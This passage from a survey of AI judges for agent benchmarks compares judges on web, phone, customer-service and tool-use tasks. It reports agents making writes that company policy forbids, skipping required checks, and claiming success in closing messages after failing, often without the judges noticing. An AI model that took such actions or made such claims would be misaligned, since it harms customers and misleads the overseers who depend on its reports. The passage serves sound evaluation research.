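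They call the o4-mini version's recall relatively low but give no figure. Rearranging the formula above gives one, since recall equals precision times the ratio of reported to true successes. Applied to the three benchmarks for which they report success rates, it gives the last column of this table:

| Grader | Precision, all five benchmarks | Recall, three benchmarks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
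| Rules | 83.8% | 52% |
| GPT-4o with accessibility tree | 69.8% | 81% |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o | 73.7% | 73% |
| WebJudge-7B | 75.7% | 58% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 82.0% | 48% |

WebJudge with o4-mini missed slightly more successes than the fixed rules did. It was strictest on WorkArena++, where it passed about 10 runs and the experts passed 52. Its success rates differed from the experts' by 10.5 points on average, compared with 9.8 for the rules and 5.9 for WebJudge with GPT-4o. A strict enough judge misses successes just as fixed rules do, so the contrast between judges and rules in the original study partly reflects how lenient its judges were.

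### Newer judges on phone tasks

All of these results come from older models. MobileJudgeBench, which Wang, Gu and colleagues released in August 2026, has 931 trajectories from six phone benchmarks covering 59 apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each trajectory, and pairs of them agreed on 88.4% of verdicts before discussion. The study tested 30 judges by combining six judging methods with five models. Their agreement with the human labels ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

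The best judge on phone tasks was Gemini 3 Flash, given a simple prompt and screenshots from the whole run. Its precision was 87.6%, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o on web tasks, but precision also rises when agents succeed more often. Humans judged 53% of the phone runs successful and only about 27% of the web runs. The shares of failed runs that the judges passed work out to be similar, at about 15% for Gemini 3 Flash on phones and 13% for GPT-4o on the web. The higher precision is therefore no evidence that judges catch more failures, but because the tasks differ, the comparison does not show that judges have stopped improving.

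The rules did much better on phones than on the web. AndroidWorld, one of the six benchmarks, checks success with programs that inspect the state of the device, so the wording of an answer often doesn't matter. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that these checks had 98.6% precision and 87.2% recall. The checks still rejected more successful runs than they accepted failed runs, but they rejected far fewer successful runs than the web rules did. They agreed with the human labels on 94.6% of AndroidWorld runs, and the best judge agreed on 95.1%, a difference of one run.

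Whether a judge was too lenient or too strict depended largely on its model. The researchers looked at runs that at least four of the five existing methods misjudged. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78 such runs, including 71 failures that the judges marked as successes. For example, when a user asked for the nearest parking lot, the judges accepted any parking lot. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48, including 30 successes that the judges marked as failures. In one, the agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen, and the judges missed the folder because they relied on the last screenshot.

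WebJudge was strict here too. With GPT-5-mini it had 92.2% precision, and its 87.6% agreement with humans implies a recall of about 84%. The simple prompt on the same model had 88.3% precision and 95.1% recall, and used about a twentieth of the text and image input. The released WebJudge-7B, which Xue and colleagues trained on web runs, agreed with humans only 76.3% of the time, less than any of the 30 judges.

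To measure the effect on rankings, the study treated each model on each benchmark as a separate agent, which gave 24 agents. Gemini 3 Flash with the simple prompt nearly reproduced the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The lowest correlation was 0.69, for a mainly text-based method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of judge moved agents by up to 13 places. This figure overstates the risk for an ordinary leaderboard, because the list mixes benchmarks of different difficulty and several agents are nearly tied. Four of them have success rates between 50.0% and 51.6% as judged by humans, so small errors can move them many places.

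Judges that agreed more often with humans also ranked the agents better, but a judge's precision was unrelated to the quality of its ranking. For example, the text-based judge using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 91.1%, higher than the best judge's, but it missed a third of all successes. It missed more of them for some agents than for others, which distorted its ranking.

*AgentRewardBench* uses precision as its main measure because developers use judges to choose training data. Wang, Gu and colleagues found weak support for this choice when they trained a phone agent twice, once on verdicts from GPT-5.2 and once on verdicts from Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Both judges agreed with humans on 88.8% of AndroidWorld runs, but GPT-5.2 had 93.7% precision and Qwen had 80.2%. At its best point in training, the agent trained with GPT-5.2 solved 42.6% of the easy tasks, compared with 39.9% for the agent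 trained with Qwen. By the end of training, the two agents were tied on the full set of tasks.

### Judging steps and written criteria

A verdict on a whole run does not show where the agent went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals that the agent must reach in order, and people labeled every step. For each step, the judge must identify the subgoal the agent is pursuing, decide whether that subgoal is feasible, and then decide whether the step advances or completes it.

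The judge received the whole run in one request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle requests of that size, so the study has no results for other vendors' judges. The table compares the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, with a second human who labelled the same runs independently. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives the "yes" and "no" labels equal weight, with 100 as a perfect score:

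| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does the step target? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising a finished subgoal, but far worse at recognising an impossible one. Humans marked 15.3% of subgoals as infeasible, while the judge marked only 5.1%. Reasoning made this worse, since the same model marked 9.7% with reasoning turned off. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that judging feasibility is partly subjective. An option that seems missing may be hidden in a menu the agent has not opened. But people agreed with each other far more often than the judge agreed with them, so ambiguity explains only part of the gap.

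For its leaderboard, the benchmark takes feasibility from the human labels and uses the judge to decide which subgoals the agent completed. The judge was right about completion for 94.1% of subgoals, and the second human for 95.6%. But the leaderboard counts a task only if the agent completed every feasible subgoal. With about nine subgoals per task, the judge would make no mistakes on only 57% of tasks if its errors were independent. The final verdicts are probably more accurate than that, because errors tend to cluster and many do not change the result for the task.

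*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether phone agents can fill in details that a user leaves out, such as which restaurant is "my usual". The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, marks about five specific criteria per task, and the agent succeeds only if it meets all of them. On 100 runs, the judge agreed with human labels on 95.7% of criteria (kappa 0.89) and 97.0% of task verdicts (kappa 0.94). Agreement was higher for whole tasks, presumably because agents failed more than half of the tasks and often missed several criteria at once, in which case a mistake by the judge on one criterion doesn't change the verdict.

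This judge's task is easier than that of the judges in AgentRewardBench because it receives the user's profile and the intended values, such as a table for three at 7:30 p.m., and does not have to work out what success means. Its instructions are to apply each criterion literally, even if the original request seems to demand more or less. A written criterion that the agent must complete the purchase would make a judge less likely to pass a run that stopped at the cart. The runs are also short, averaging 21 to 26 actions.

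The human labels may be less reliable than the high agreement suggests, because the two annotators each labelled a different half of the runs and nobody measured how often they would agree. The criteria also take work to prepare. Eight people revised the candidate tasks and their criteria, and two more checked the revised tasks by carrying them out in the simulator. Ning and colleagues kept 130 of the 188 candidates.

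## Tau2-bench: a consistent judge that passes forbidden actions

Customer-service agents have to follow a written company policy, which sometimes requires them to refuse a request. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a second language model playing the customer. In the airline domain, the agent works with a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and has six tools that read the database and six that change it. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks, 115 retail tasks, and a set of telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools.

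Each task comes with a stored solution. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a run in the airline or retail domain succeeds if the final database is correct and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires. The score doesn't depend on how polite the agent was or how it reached the result. An agent can also fail because of the simulated customer's mistakes. Barres and colleagues reviewed conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both parts and found that the customer had made success impossible in 13% of airline runs and 12% of retail runs.

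### A forbidden cancellation

In Im's main example, a customer asks an airline agent for a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent calls the cancellation tool anyway, the database records the change, and the conversation ends politely.

The benchmark fails this run because the reservation still exists in the stored solution, but the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, passes it. The transcript shows a customer who wanted a cancellation and got one, and the judge was not given the policy, so it had little evidence that the cancellation was forbidden.

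Im also scored the run with a simple rule-based check that makes no model call. It compares two facts, whether the stored solution includes a write and whether the agent made one:

| | Agent made a write | Agent made no write |
|---|---|---|
| Solution includes a write | Pass | Fail (missed action) |
| Solution includes no write | Fail (forbidden write) | Pass (correct refusal) |

The cancellation is a forbidden write, so the run fails.

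### What each evaluator knows

Im applied four evaluators to 2,160 runs by agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, with 24 runs for each of 90 airline and retail tasks.

| Evaluator | What it knows about the run | What it compares this with | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | Final database and actions | Stored final state and required actions | A skipped check that happened to do no harm |
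| Judge | Customer's instructions, messages and tool calls | The customer's request | A breach of a rule found only in the policy |
| Judge with policy | The same | The request and the policy | Facts missing from the transcript |
| Two-fact rule | Whether a write succeeded | Whether the solution includes a write | A write with the wrong content |

The judge with the policy has nearly all the information a careful human reviewer would have, but it must infer what the agent should have done because it isn't shown the answer stored in the benchmark.

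### High repeatability, low validity

The judge gave the same verdict in both of its calls on 98.2% of runs, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2%. It passed 1,136 of the 1,153 runs that the benchmark passed and 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark failed. The agents' success rate was 95.6% by the judge's verdicts and 53.4% by the benchmark's.

The judge agreed with the benchmark on 56.2% of runs, barely better than the 53.4% it would have reached by passing every run without reading it. These counts give a kappa of about 0.07. The judge's leniency also explains much of its repeatability, since two calls that each passed 95% of runs at random would match about 90% of the time.

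To find out which evaluator was right, Im used the 120 human-labelled runs. The annotators, Im and a colleague, saw neither the evaluators' verdicts nor the stored solutions. They answered three questions about each run:

- **Task:** did the agent handle a legitimate request correctly, or properly refuse an illegitimate one?
- **Policy:** did the agent comply with the company's policy?
- **Commitment:** was it right to change the database, or to leave it alone?

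They disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the runs and settled those cases in a meeting. Im chose the sample partly based on how the evaluators disagreed, so the percentages below are weighted to represent all 2,160 runs.

On the task question, the benchmark agreed with the human labels on 81.8% of runs, the two-fact rule on 76.6%, the judge with the policy on 62.2% and the judge without it on 58.4%. Passing every run would have given 56.8% agreement. The judge without the policy wrongly passed 39.9% of all runs and wrongly failed 1.8%. The benchmark wrongly passed 7.0% and wrongly failed 11.2%, so it rejected some valid work, like the fixed rules in AgentRewardBench. The agreement figures imply that when the judge and the benchmark disagreed, the benchmark was right about three times in four.

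### Stronger judges, with and without the policy

The labelled sample included 11 forbidden writes. The judge passed all 11, both with and without the policy. Im's code had shortened the longer transcripts, so Im ran the judge again on complete ones and also tried two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column counts errors on the 55 runs that the annotators had judged correct on all three questions:

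| Evaluator | Agreement on task | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Two-fact rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

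The policy made almost no difference to the two GPT-4.1 models, so missing information was not their only problem. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better without the policy, and its false passes and false failures were about equally common. With the policy, it caught all 11 forbidden writes but also failed nearly three quarters of the correct runs.

Evidence from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, suggests one reason for this strictness. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gave four judges the policy and had them grade conversations by two older agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. GPT-6 Sol rejected 79% of the conversations that the benchmark counted as successful. The policy forbids the agent to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The benchmark doesn't check this rule because breaking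 it has no effect on the database, but GPT-6 Sol cited it in 31.7% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations.

This reversed the ranking on the retail tasks. Claude's success rate was 9.0 points higher than GPT-4o's according to the benchmark, but 17.8 points lower according to GPT-6 Sol. The turn rule that GPT-6 Sol applied is real, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. But the rule explains only some of the strictness, because GPT-6 Sol also rejected 236 GPT-4o conversations that the benchmark counted as successful without citing the rule for any of them.

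Not every judge becomes this strict when it has the policy. In Li's test, GPT-5 mini passed 57% of failed conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 was more balanced, but it still misjudged at least a quarter of the successes and at least a quarter of the failures.

### Eleven cases and a rule that knows part of the answer

The two-fact rule could not have missed any of the 11 forbidden writes. Im counted a run as a forbidden write if the annotators judged the commitment wrong and the agent had made a write that the stored solution did not include. The second condition is the same test the rule applies.

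A fairer comparison uses all 53 runs in which the annotators judged the commitment wrong. The benchmark caught 40 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy 34, the two-fact rule 24, and GPT-4.1-mini between 6 and 9 depending on its input. In 25 of the 29 runs that the rule missed, the agent made an expected write but got its content or timing wrong. Changing the wrong reservation would be one such error. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed more correct runs than the rule did, and the two did not differ significantly in overall agreement with the human labels.

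Eleven cases are also too few for precise rates. If the cases were independent, passing 11 of 11 would be compatible with a true pass rate as low as about 72%, and passing 6 of 11 would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Runs of the same task resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. All the judges and agents came from OpenAI, and one of the two annotators designed the study.

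How much this kind of error matters depends on the tasks. When agents had no added safeguards, the two-fact rule flagged forbidden writes in 19.3% of airline runs but only 0.8% of retail runs. The airline tasks contain many requests that the agent must refuse. On a benchmark with few such requests, a lenient judge would have fewer chances to make this mistake, and the rule would catch less.

Im suggests that companies could use the rule on live services by specifying, for each type of request, whether the agent should make a write. This would work for requests that the policy always forbids, but whether a cancellation is allowed depends on details such as when the customer booked. Someone or something would first have to apply the policy to each case, which is what the judge with the policy failed to do.

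### Policy compliance and skipped checks

All four evaluators judged policy compliance less accurately than if they had answered "compliant" every time. They agreed with the human labels 59.5% to 67.2% of the time, while always answering "compliant" would have scored 68.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.0% when given the policy.

The human labels are weakest here too. After disagreeing on 35% of runs, the annotators decided to judge compliance by the state at the end of the conversation and labelled the runs again. By that standard, an agent that skips a required check but happens to get the right result would probably count as compliant.

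*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. For example, a customer says they booked a flight this morning, and the agent cancels it without looking up the booking date. If the customer is telling the truth, the final database is correct and the benchmark passes the run. But the same agent would have made a forbidden cancellation if the customer had lied.

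Their method uses code generated from the policy to work out which facts the agent needed before each write, then searches the earlier tool calls for any lookup that would have supplied them. They tested six models on a corrected version of the airline tasks. In 8% to 17% of the runs that included a write, the agent skipped a required check but still reached the correct final state.

One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand to test the method. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 found every skipped check with no false alarms, but more than half of the flags from GPT-5.1-Codex's code were wrong. The check agents skipped most often was confirming that a new flight was available. The benchmark had no dedicated tool for this, so the researchers added one, though they also accepted other lookups that gave the same information. The rate of skipped checks therefore depends partly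 on how the researchers read the policy and which tools they chose.

### Confident endings

A polite closing message can also make a failed task look successful. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, collected 9,876 tau2-bench runs from the public leaderboard and found 1,730 failures. In 616 of them, the agent's last message claimed success, for instance by telling the customer that a refund had gone through. A program identified these cases by searching the last messages of failed runs for such wording, so they could include agents that truthfully reported making a cancellation the rules forbade.

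Advani tested whether five judges could tell these runs from real successes. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, when the agent's last message was removed. It scored 0.58 with the message included. It scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's own task specification, so having the relevant information was again not enough to identify false successes reliably.

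A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.67. Much of what it had learned was vocabulary specific to one domain, so it is not a general replacement for a judge.

People can also get a good impression from a conversation that achieves nothing. In *GAUGE* (2026), a step limit cut one agent off in the middle of its tasks. It completed none of them, but a human panel rated their satisfaction with it at 4.64 out of 7, compared with 4.15 for a standard agent that completed 67% of its tasks. The panel was rating satisfaction, not correctness, but its ratings show that the tone of a conversation reveals little about the result.

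A confident last message does not always mislead judges. In Li's randomised test on software repairs, the judges could read the code that the agent had changed. Adding the agent's closing message had no detectable effect on how often Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini or GPT-6 Sol accepted a failed repair. The changes ranged from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 0.6. The judges may have had less need to rely on the agent's account because they could examine the work itself.

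## AgentJudgeBench: grading tool calls with and without a reference answer

A tool call names a function and gives it arguments, such as an order number or a date, and one request may need several calls. In an example from *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a user asks whether a $184.73 purchase at 9:45 in the morning is unusual for them. The reference answer has three calls. One compares the time with the user's habits, one compares the amount, and the last combines the two results.

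A grader can check here whether the agent chose the right tools from the 14 on offer, gave each one the arguments it needs, put the calls in a workable order, and covered both the time and the amount. An agent can fail only one of these checks, and a single pass-or-fail verdict does not show which one.

### ToolEval and unsolvable requests

ToolEval, an early judge of tool use, was introduced in *ToolLLM* (2023), which trained models to use more than 16,000 real web services. ToolEval used ChatGPT to judge whether an agent had completed a request and which of two attempts was better, taking a majority vote over at least four replies. On samples from 300 instructions per method, ChatGPT agreed with human annotators on 87.1% of pass verdicts and 80.3% of comparisons.

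Its pass rate had a flaw that this agreement figure does not reflect. *EcoAct* (2024) explains that the judge first decided whether the available tools could answer a request, and that requests judged unsolvable counted as passes. If the judge calls 40 of 100 requests unsolvable and the agent solves 30 of the other 60, the pass rate is 70%, although the agent solved only half of the requests judged solvable.

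*StableToolBench* (2024) had three models decide in advance which requests were solvable, kept 765 of them, and scored every agent on that fixed set. It also replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge because the older model was too weak. On one part of the same benchmark, *AnyTool* (2024) found that GPT-4 agreed with humans on 96.5% of verdicts, compared with 73.9% for GPT-3.5. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) moved to GPT-4o and added a separate score for whether the final answer meets the request. The small model that assigns this score was 88.3% accurate in a human check of only 77 answers.

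### How AgentJudgeBench scores a judge

These studies each gave one overall agreement figure. AgentJudgeBench separates the four parts of a tool call and also varies the difficulty of the request and whether the judge sees a reference answer. It has 3,808 synthetic tasks from 15 business domains, each with 8 to 19 available tools and 2 to 5 expected calls. Each request has an easy, a medium and a hard version; the harder versions are vaguer but have the same reference calls.

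Five models wrote the calls: SmolLM3-3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4. They only planned the calls and did not run them. Six judges then graded each plan twice, once with the reference answer and once without, which produced 321,648 pairs of evaluations. The judges were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B.

The standard of comparison is a program that gives each plan four scores between 0 and 1:

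- **Tool selection** starts at 1 and loses a share for every missing or extra tool.
- **Arguments** get 1 per call if the argument names match the reference exactly, 0.5 if there are extra names and 0 if any are missing.
- **Order** is the share of positions at which the plan has the same tool as the reference.
- **Coverage** is the share of expected tools that appear anywhere in the plan.

The order score is harsh. A plan that skips the first of three calls gets 0 for order, because the other two each move up one place. In the purchase example, Llama 3.3 70B checked the amount before the time. Neither check depends on the other, so the swap is harmless, but the program gave it 0.33 for order. QwQ-32B gave it full marks, and the benchmark counts the difference as a disagreement.

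Each judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 on the same four measures. If $p$ is the program's score and $\ell$ the judge's, their match is

$$1 - |p - \ell|,$$

and the average match is what Verma and colleagues call alignment. It isn't an agreement rate, since a judge that gives 1 where the program gives 0.67 still earns two thirds of the credit.

### Judges that give nearly full marks

A judge that gave every plan full marks without reading it would have $\ell = 1$ throughout, so its match would equal $p$. Its alignment would therefore be the average score of the plans themselves, which Verma and colleagues also publish. This table averages their figures over the five models that wrote the plans:

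| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks for everything (calculated) | 88.9% | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Average of six judges, no reference | 90.5% | 86.5% | 78.6% |
| Average of six judges, with reference | 88.9% | 85.8% | 80.9% |
| QwQ-32B, with reference | 92.3% | 88.9% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reference | 85.1% | 82.1% | 78.0% |

Alignment fell by 11.9 points from easy to hard requests without the reference answer, and by 8.0 points with it. The reference raised the average judge's alignment only on hard requests, by 2.3 points, and lowered it by 1.6 points on easy ones.

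Verma and colleagues report that on hard requests without a reference, all six judges score between 77% and 82% for most of the models, whatever the judge's size. They attribute this ceiling mainly to the difficulty of the task. The first row of the table suggests a simpler explanation: the models make more mistakes on vague requests, and the judges rarely detect them. On Llama 3.3 70B's hard plans, a judge that gave everything full marks would score 84.5%, and the six judges scored between 83.3% and 84.6%. Different ways of averaging shift these figures by up to 1.5 points, so the judges may have detected slightly more or fewer mistakes than the table implies.

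The judges' instructions encouraged this leniency by telling them to give 1.0 unless they saw a clear violation. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to 0.5, alignment on hard requests rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B's plans and 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B's, but by no more than 1 point for the other three models' plans. Letting QwQ-32B reason before it answered changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points.

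Pairs of judges gave identical scores 92.6% of the time without a reference answer and 79.1% of the time with one. They agreed more often without a reference because nearly all of them gave full marks, which is also why a panel of all six judges did no better than the best single judge.

Some of the apparent mistakes on hard requests may not be mistakes, because when a request is vague enough, another plan can be just as good as the reference calls. Three models reviewed 198 of the rewritten requests, and all three agreed for only 76.8% of them that the reference calls still fitted the hard version.

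### What the reference changes

The effect of the reference depended on the judge and the measure. These are the changes in alignment, in percentage points, when the judge could see it:

| Judge | Tool selection | Arguments | Order | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +6.5 | −0.1 | +4.9 | +2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +6.6 | −0.2 | +3.5 | +1.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −11.0 | −0.2 | +6.9 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +3.2 | −1.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 |
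| GPT-5.4 | −0.9 | +0.2 | −8.4 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.3 | −0.1 | −16.2 | +1.0 |

QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B used the reference answer to catch wrong tools and calls in the wrong order. The reference made almost no difference to the argument scores, since a judge can look up the argument names in the tool descriptions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 were much worse at grading order when they saw the reference. Verma and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, where the judge follows the reference's order too rigidly. But the scoring program is just as rigid, and their own examples show judges being too lenient. In one, Gemini saw the reference and still gave full marks for order to a plan that left out the last of three steps.

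AgentJudgeBench also tested two judges with a wrong reference, taken from a different task. QwQ-32B scored almost the same as it did with no reference. Gemini's alignment on hard plans was 78.9% with either the right or the wrong reference, and 84.6% with none. A judge that compared the plans with the wrong reference would have failed nearly all of them, so Gemini seems to have reacted more to the presence of a reference than to its content.

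The judge's instructions also differ between the two conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference. With the reference, the judge must check that all required tools are present and assume that the scoring program is right. Without it, the judge must accept any tool that could plausibly help.

AgentJudgeBench also does not test whether judges notice wrong argument values, such as a wrong amount or recipient. Both the program and the judges check argument names but ignore the values, so a plan that refunds $500 instead of $50 can get a perfect score.

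Human annotators checked the program's scores on 120 hard plans, one annotator per plan. They accepted 92.7% of the scores overall but only 82.5% of those for arguments, mainly because the program penalises optional arguments that the tool allows. Verma and colleagues also used the annotators' labels to identify GPT-OSS-120B as the judge closest to human opinion. That ranking is doubtful because the annotators rejected only 35 of 480 scores, which could change a judge's average by at most 7.3 points, yet the reported averages of four judges changed by more.

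### A skipped check, worked through

Another way to test a judge against a known answer is to plant one fault in a correct run and see whether the judge detects it. Mohammadi (2026) did this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk, where a scripted agent always follows the procedure.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund and is owed the full price. The script looks up the customer, the order and the policy, checks that the order is eligible, issues the refund and writes a reply. To plant a fault, Mohammadi's code deletes the eligibility check and runs the remaining calls again. The refund tool doesn't require the check, so the customer still gets the right amount and the same reply. Mohammadi calls this fault silent because the outcome is still correct. A loud fault, such as refunding the wrong amount, changes the outcome.

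One judge, the small 2024 model Qwen2.5 14B, saw only the request and the reply. These were the same for the correct run and the faulty one, so it couldn't tell them apart. But it tended to flag refunds, and marked 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds as faulty. At that rate it would also flag 76% of the runs with the skipped check, and would appear to detect the fault if a test reported only recall.

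Mohammadi therefore subtracts the false alarms on the matching correct runs:

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their correct originals flagged}.$$

In this example $\Delta$ is zero. The full test had 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. Here recall means the share of faulty runs that the judge flags:

| Judge | Recall, silent faults | Recall, loud faults | Correct runs flagged | $\Delta$ |
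|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, request and reply only | 45% | 84% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, told to check every step | 77% | 98% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check every step | 98% | 100% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Eight fixed rules | 43% | 100% | 0% | +0.60 |

Only about 5 percentage points of the 45% recall on silent faults remain after subtraction, so the 45% is not a detection rate. When Mohammadi ran the same model and prompt on newer serving software, recall on the four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged fell from between 34% and 76% to between 20% and 26%. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest recall in the table but was useless because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

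Qwen2.5 14B improved greatly when it saw every step and was told to check each one, catching every fault that left the reply unchanged, including all the skipped checks. Seeing the steps was essential, but the instruction also helped. In a further test, the judge saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, and $\Delta$ on these faults was +0.69, compared with +1.00 when it was told to check each step.

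Even then, the judge rarely compared the reply with the steps. In 50 runs, the planted fault was an invented sentence at the end of the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge caught only 9 of these faults, and 8 of the 9 were the same sentence about a voucher. AgentRewardBench found a similar weakness in judges of web agents.

### Swapped and invented tools

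*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) applies the same idea to pairwise comparison. The judge sees a correct trajectory and a damaged copy, in both orders, and should prefer the correct one. There are nine kinds of damage. One replaces a tool's name with another from the same run, one inserts a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and one corrupts an argument by changing a number or reversing a word, so "Paris" in a weather request could become "siraP". Another adds redundant steps to test whether the judge prefers a longer trajectory.

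KC has published no results for these agent tests. The measured results cover only text answers, graded by the small model Qwen2.5-7B. It preferred the undamaged answer 81.5% of the time in English and 66.0% in Swahili. These results don't show how well any judge detects a swapped tool.

The two methods also leave different evidence. Mohammadi's code reruns the altered calls, so a lookup with an invented product number fails. BabelJudge, as KC describes it, edits the written record instead, so the call might ask for "siraP" while the record still shows the weather in Paris. A judge could catch that contradiction without knowing which argument was right.

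### A judge with criteria and database changes

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that must read images and then act through 511 tools, such as by adding the right products to a shopping cart. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives the images, the conversation, every tool call and its result, the changes the agent made to the databases, and, as in iPrefBench, a list of completion criteria. It is told to trust the tool results and the databases but not the agent's own claims. A run passes only if it meets five conditions, including correct information and no side effects.

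Three experts independently labelled 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.78. Ma and colleagues compared four judges with the majority label:

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 0.71 | 4% | 27% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 87% | 0.74 | 18% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 16% | 16% |
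| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 4% | 41% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 2 of the 56 failed runs, whereas the tau2-bench judge, which had no such criteria, passed every forbidden database write in its sample. Because the sample of failed runs is small, Claude's true rate of passing them could be as high as about 12%. Claude also rejected 12 of the 44 successful runs, so it put the success rate at 34%, compared with the experts' 44%. Judges still differed in strictness despite the criteria. Qwen 3.5 agreed with the experts about as often as Claude did but put the success rate at 51%.

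Ma and colleagues did not run the judge without the criteria or the database changes, so their study can't show how much each one helped. The experts worked from the same criteria as the judge, so a wrong criterion could lead both to the same wrong verdict. To reduce that risk, reviewers checked every task beforehand, corrected about 50 of 300 and discarded 42.

The benchmark also gives partial credit for how closely the final database matches the expected one. Among runs by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 that scored at least 0.8 on this measure, about half still failed the judge's test, so comparing the databases would not have been enough. These runs usually failed because of wrong information, missed instructions or side effects.

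### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Capable agents' own mistakes are often harder to see than planted ones. In MM-ToolSandBox, about half of the failures of four strong agents came from wrong information in an otherwise correct run, often because the agent had misread an image. The result may be a valid call with a plausible but wrong value, such as a phone number with one wrong digit. A planted value such as "siraP" is much easier to notice. AgentJudgeBench also instructs its judges to ignore values altogether.

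Planted faults can also contain clues that a real run would not. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded one amount but its unchanged reply stated another. When a model acted as the agent, it stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies.

Mohammadi also used Qwen2.5 14B as the agent for 60 support requests. Rule-based checks found faults in 13 runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped before finishing the job. The judge told to check every step flagged only 6 of these, although it had flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops. The planted stops end with a message asking the customer to wait, whereas in the seven natural cases the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote an answer that sounded like a resolution. The natural error rates are uncertain because the sample is small, the same model was both agent and judge, and the checks could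 not detect two of the six kinds of fault.

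## WebDevJudge: model and human preferences between pairs of web pages

Generated web pages have no stored answer, so the usual standard is which of two pages people prefer. WebDevJudge (Li and colleagues) measures how often judges match that preference. Its judges are models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, so the scores below are out of date, but researchers still test newer judges on its page pairs.

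### From arena votes to 654 pairs

The pairs come from WebDev Arena, a public site run by LMArena (now called Arena). A visitor typed a request, two unnamed models each built a page, and the visitor voted. According to LMArena's post *WebDev Arena*, visitors chose model A in 36.6% of votes, model B in 37%, a tie in 7.8% and "both bad" in 18%. Li and colleagues especially distrusted the "both bad" votes, because people differ on what counts as bad and such a vote can hide a clear difference between two flawed pages.

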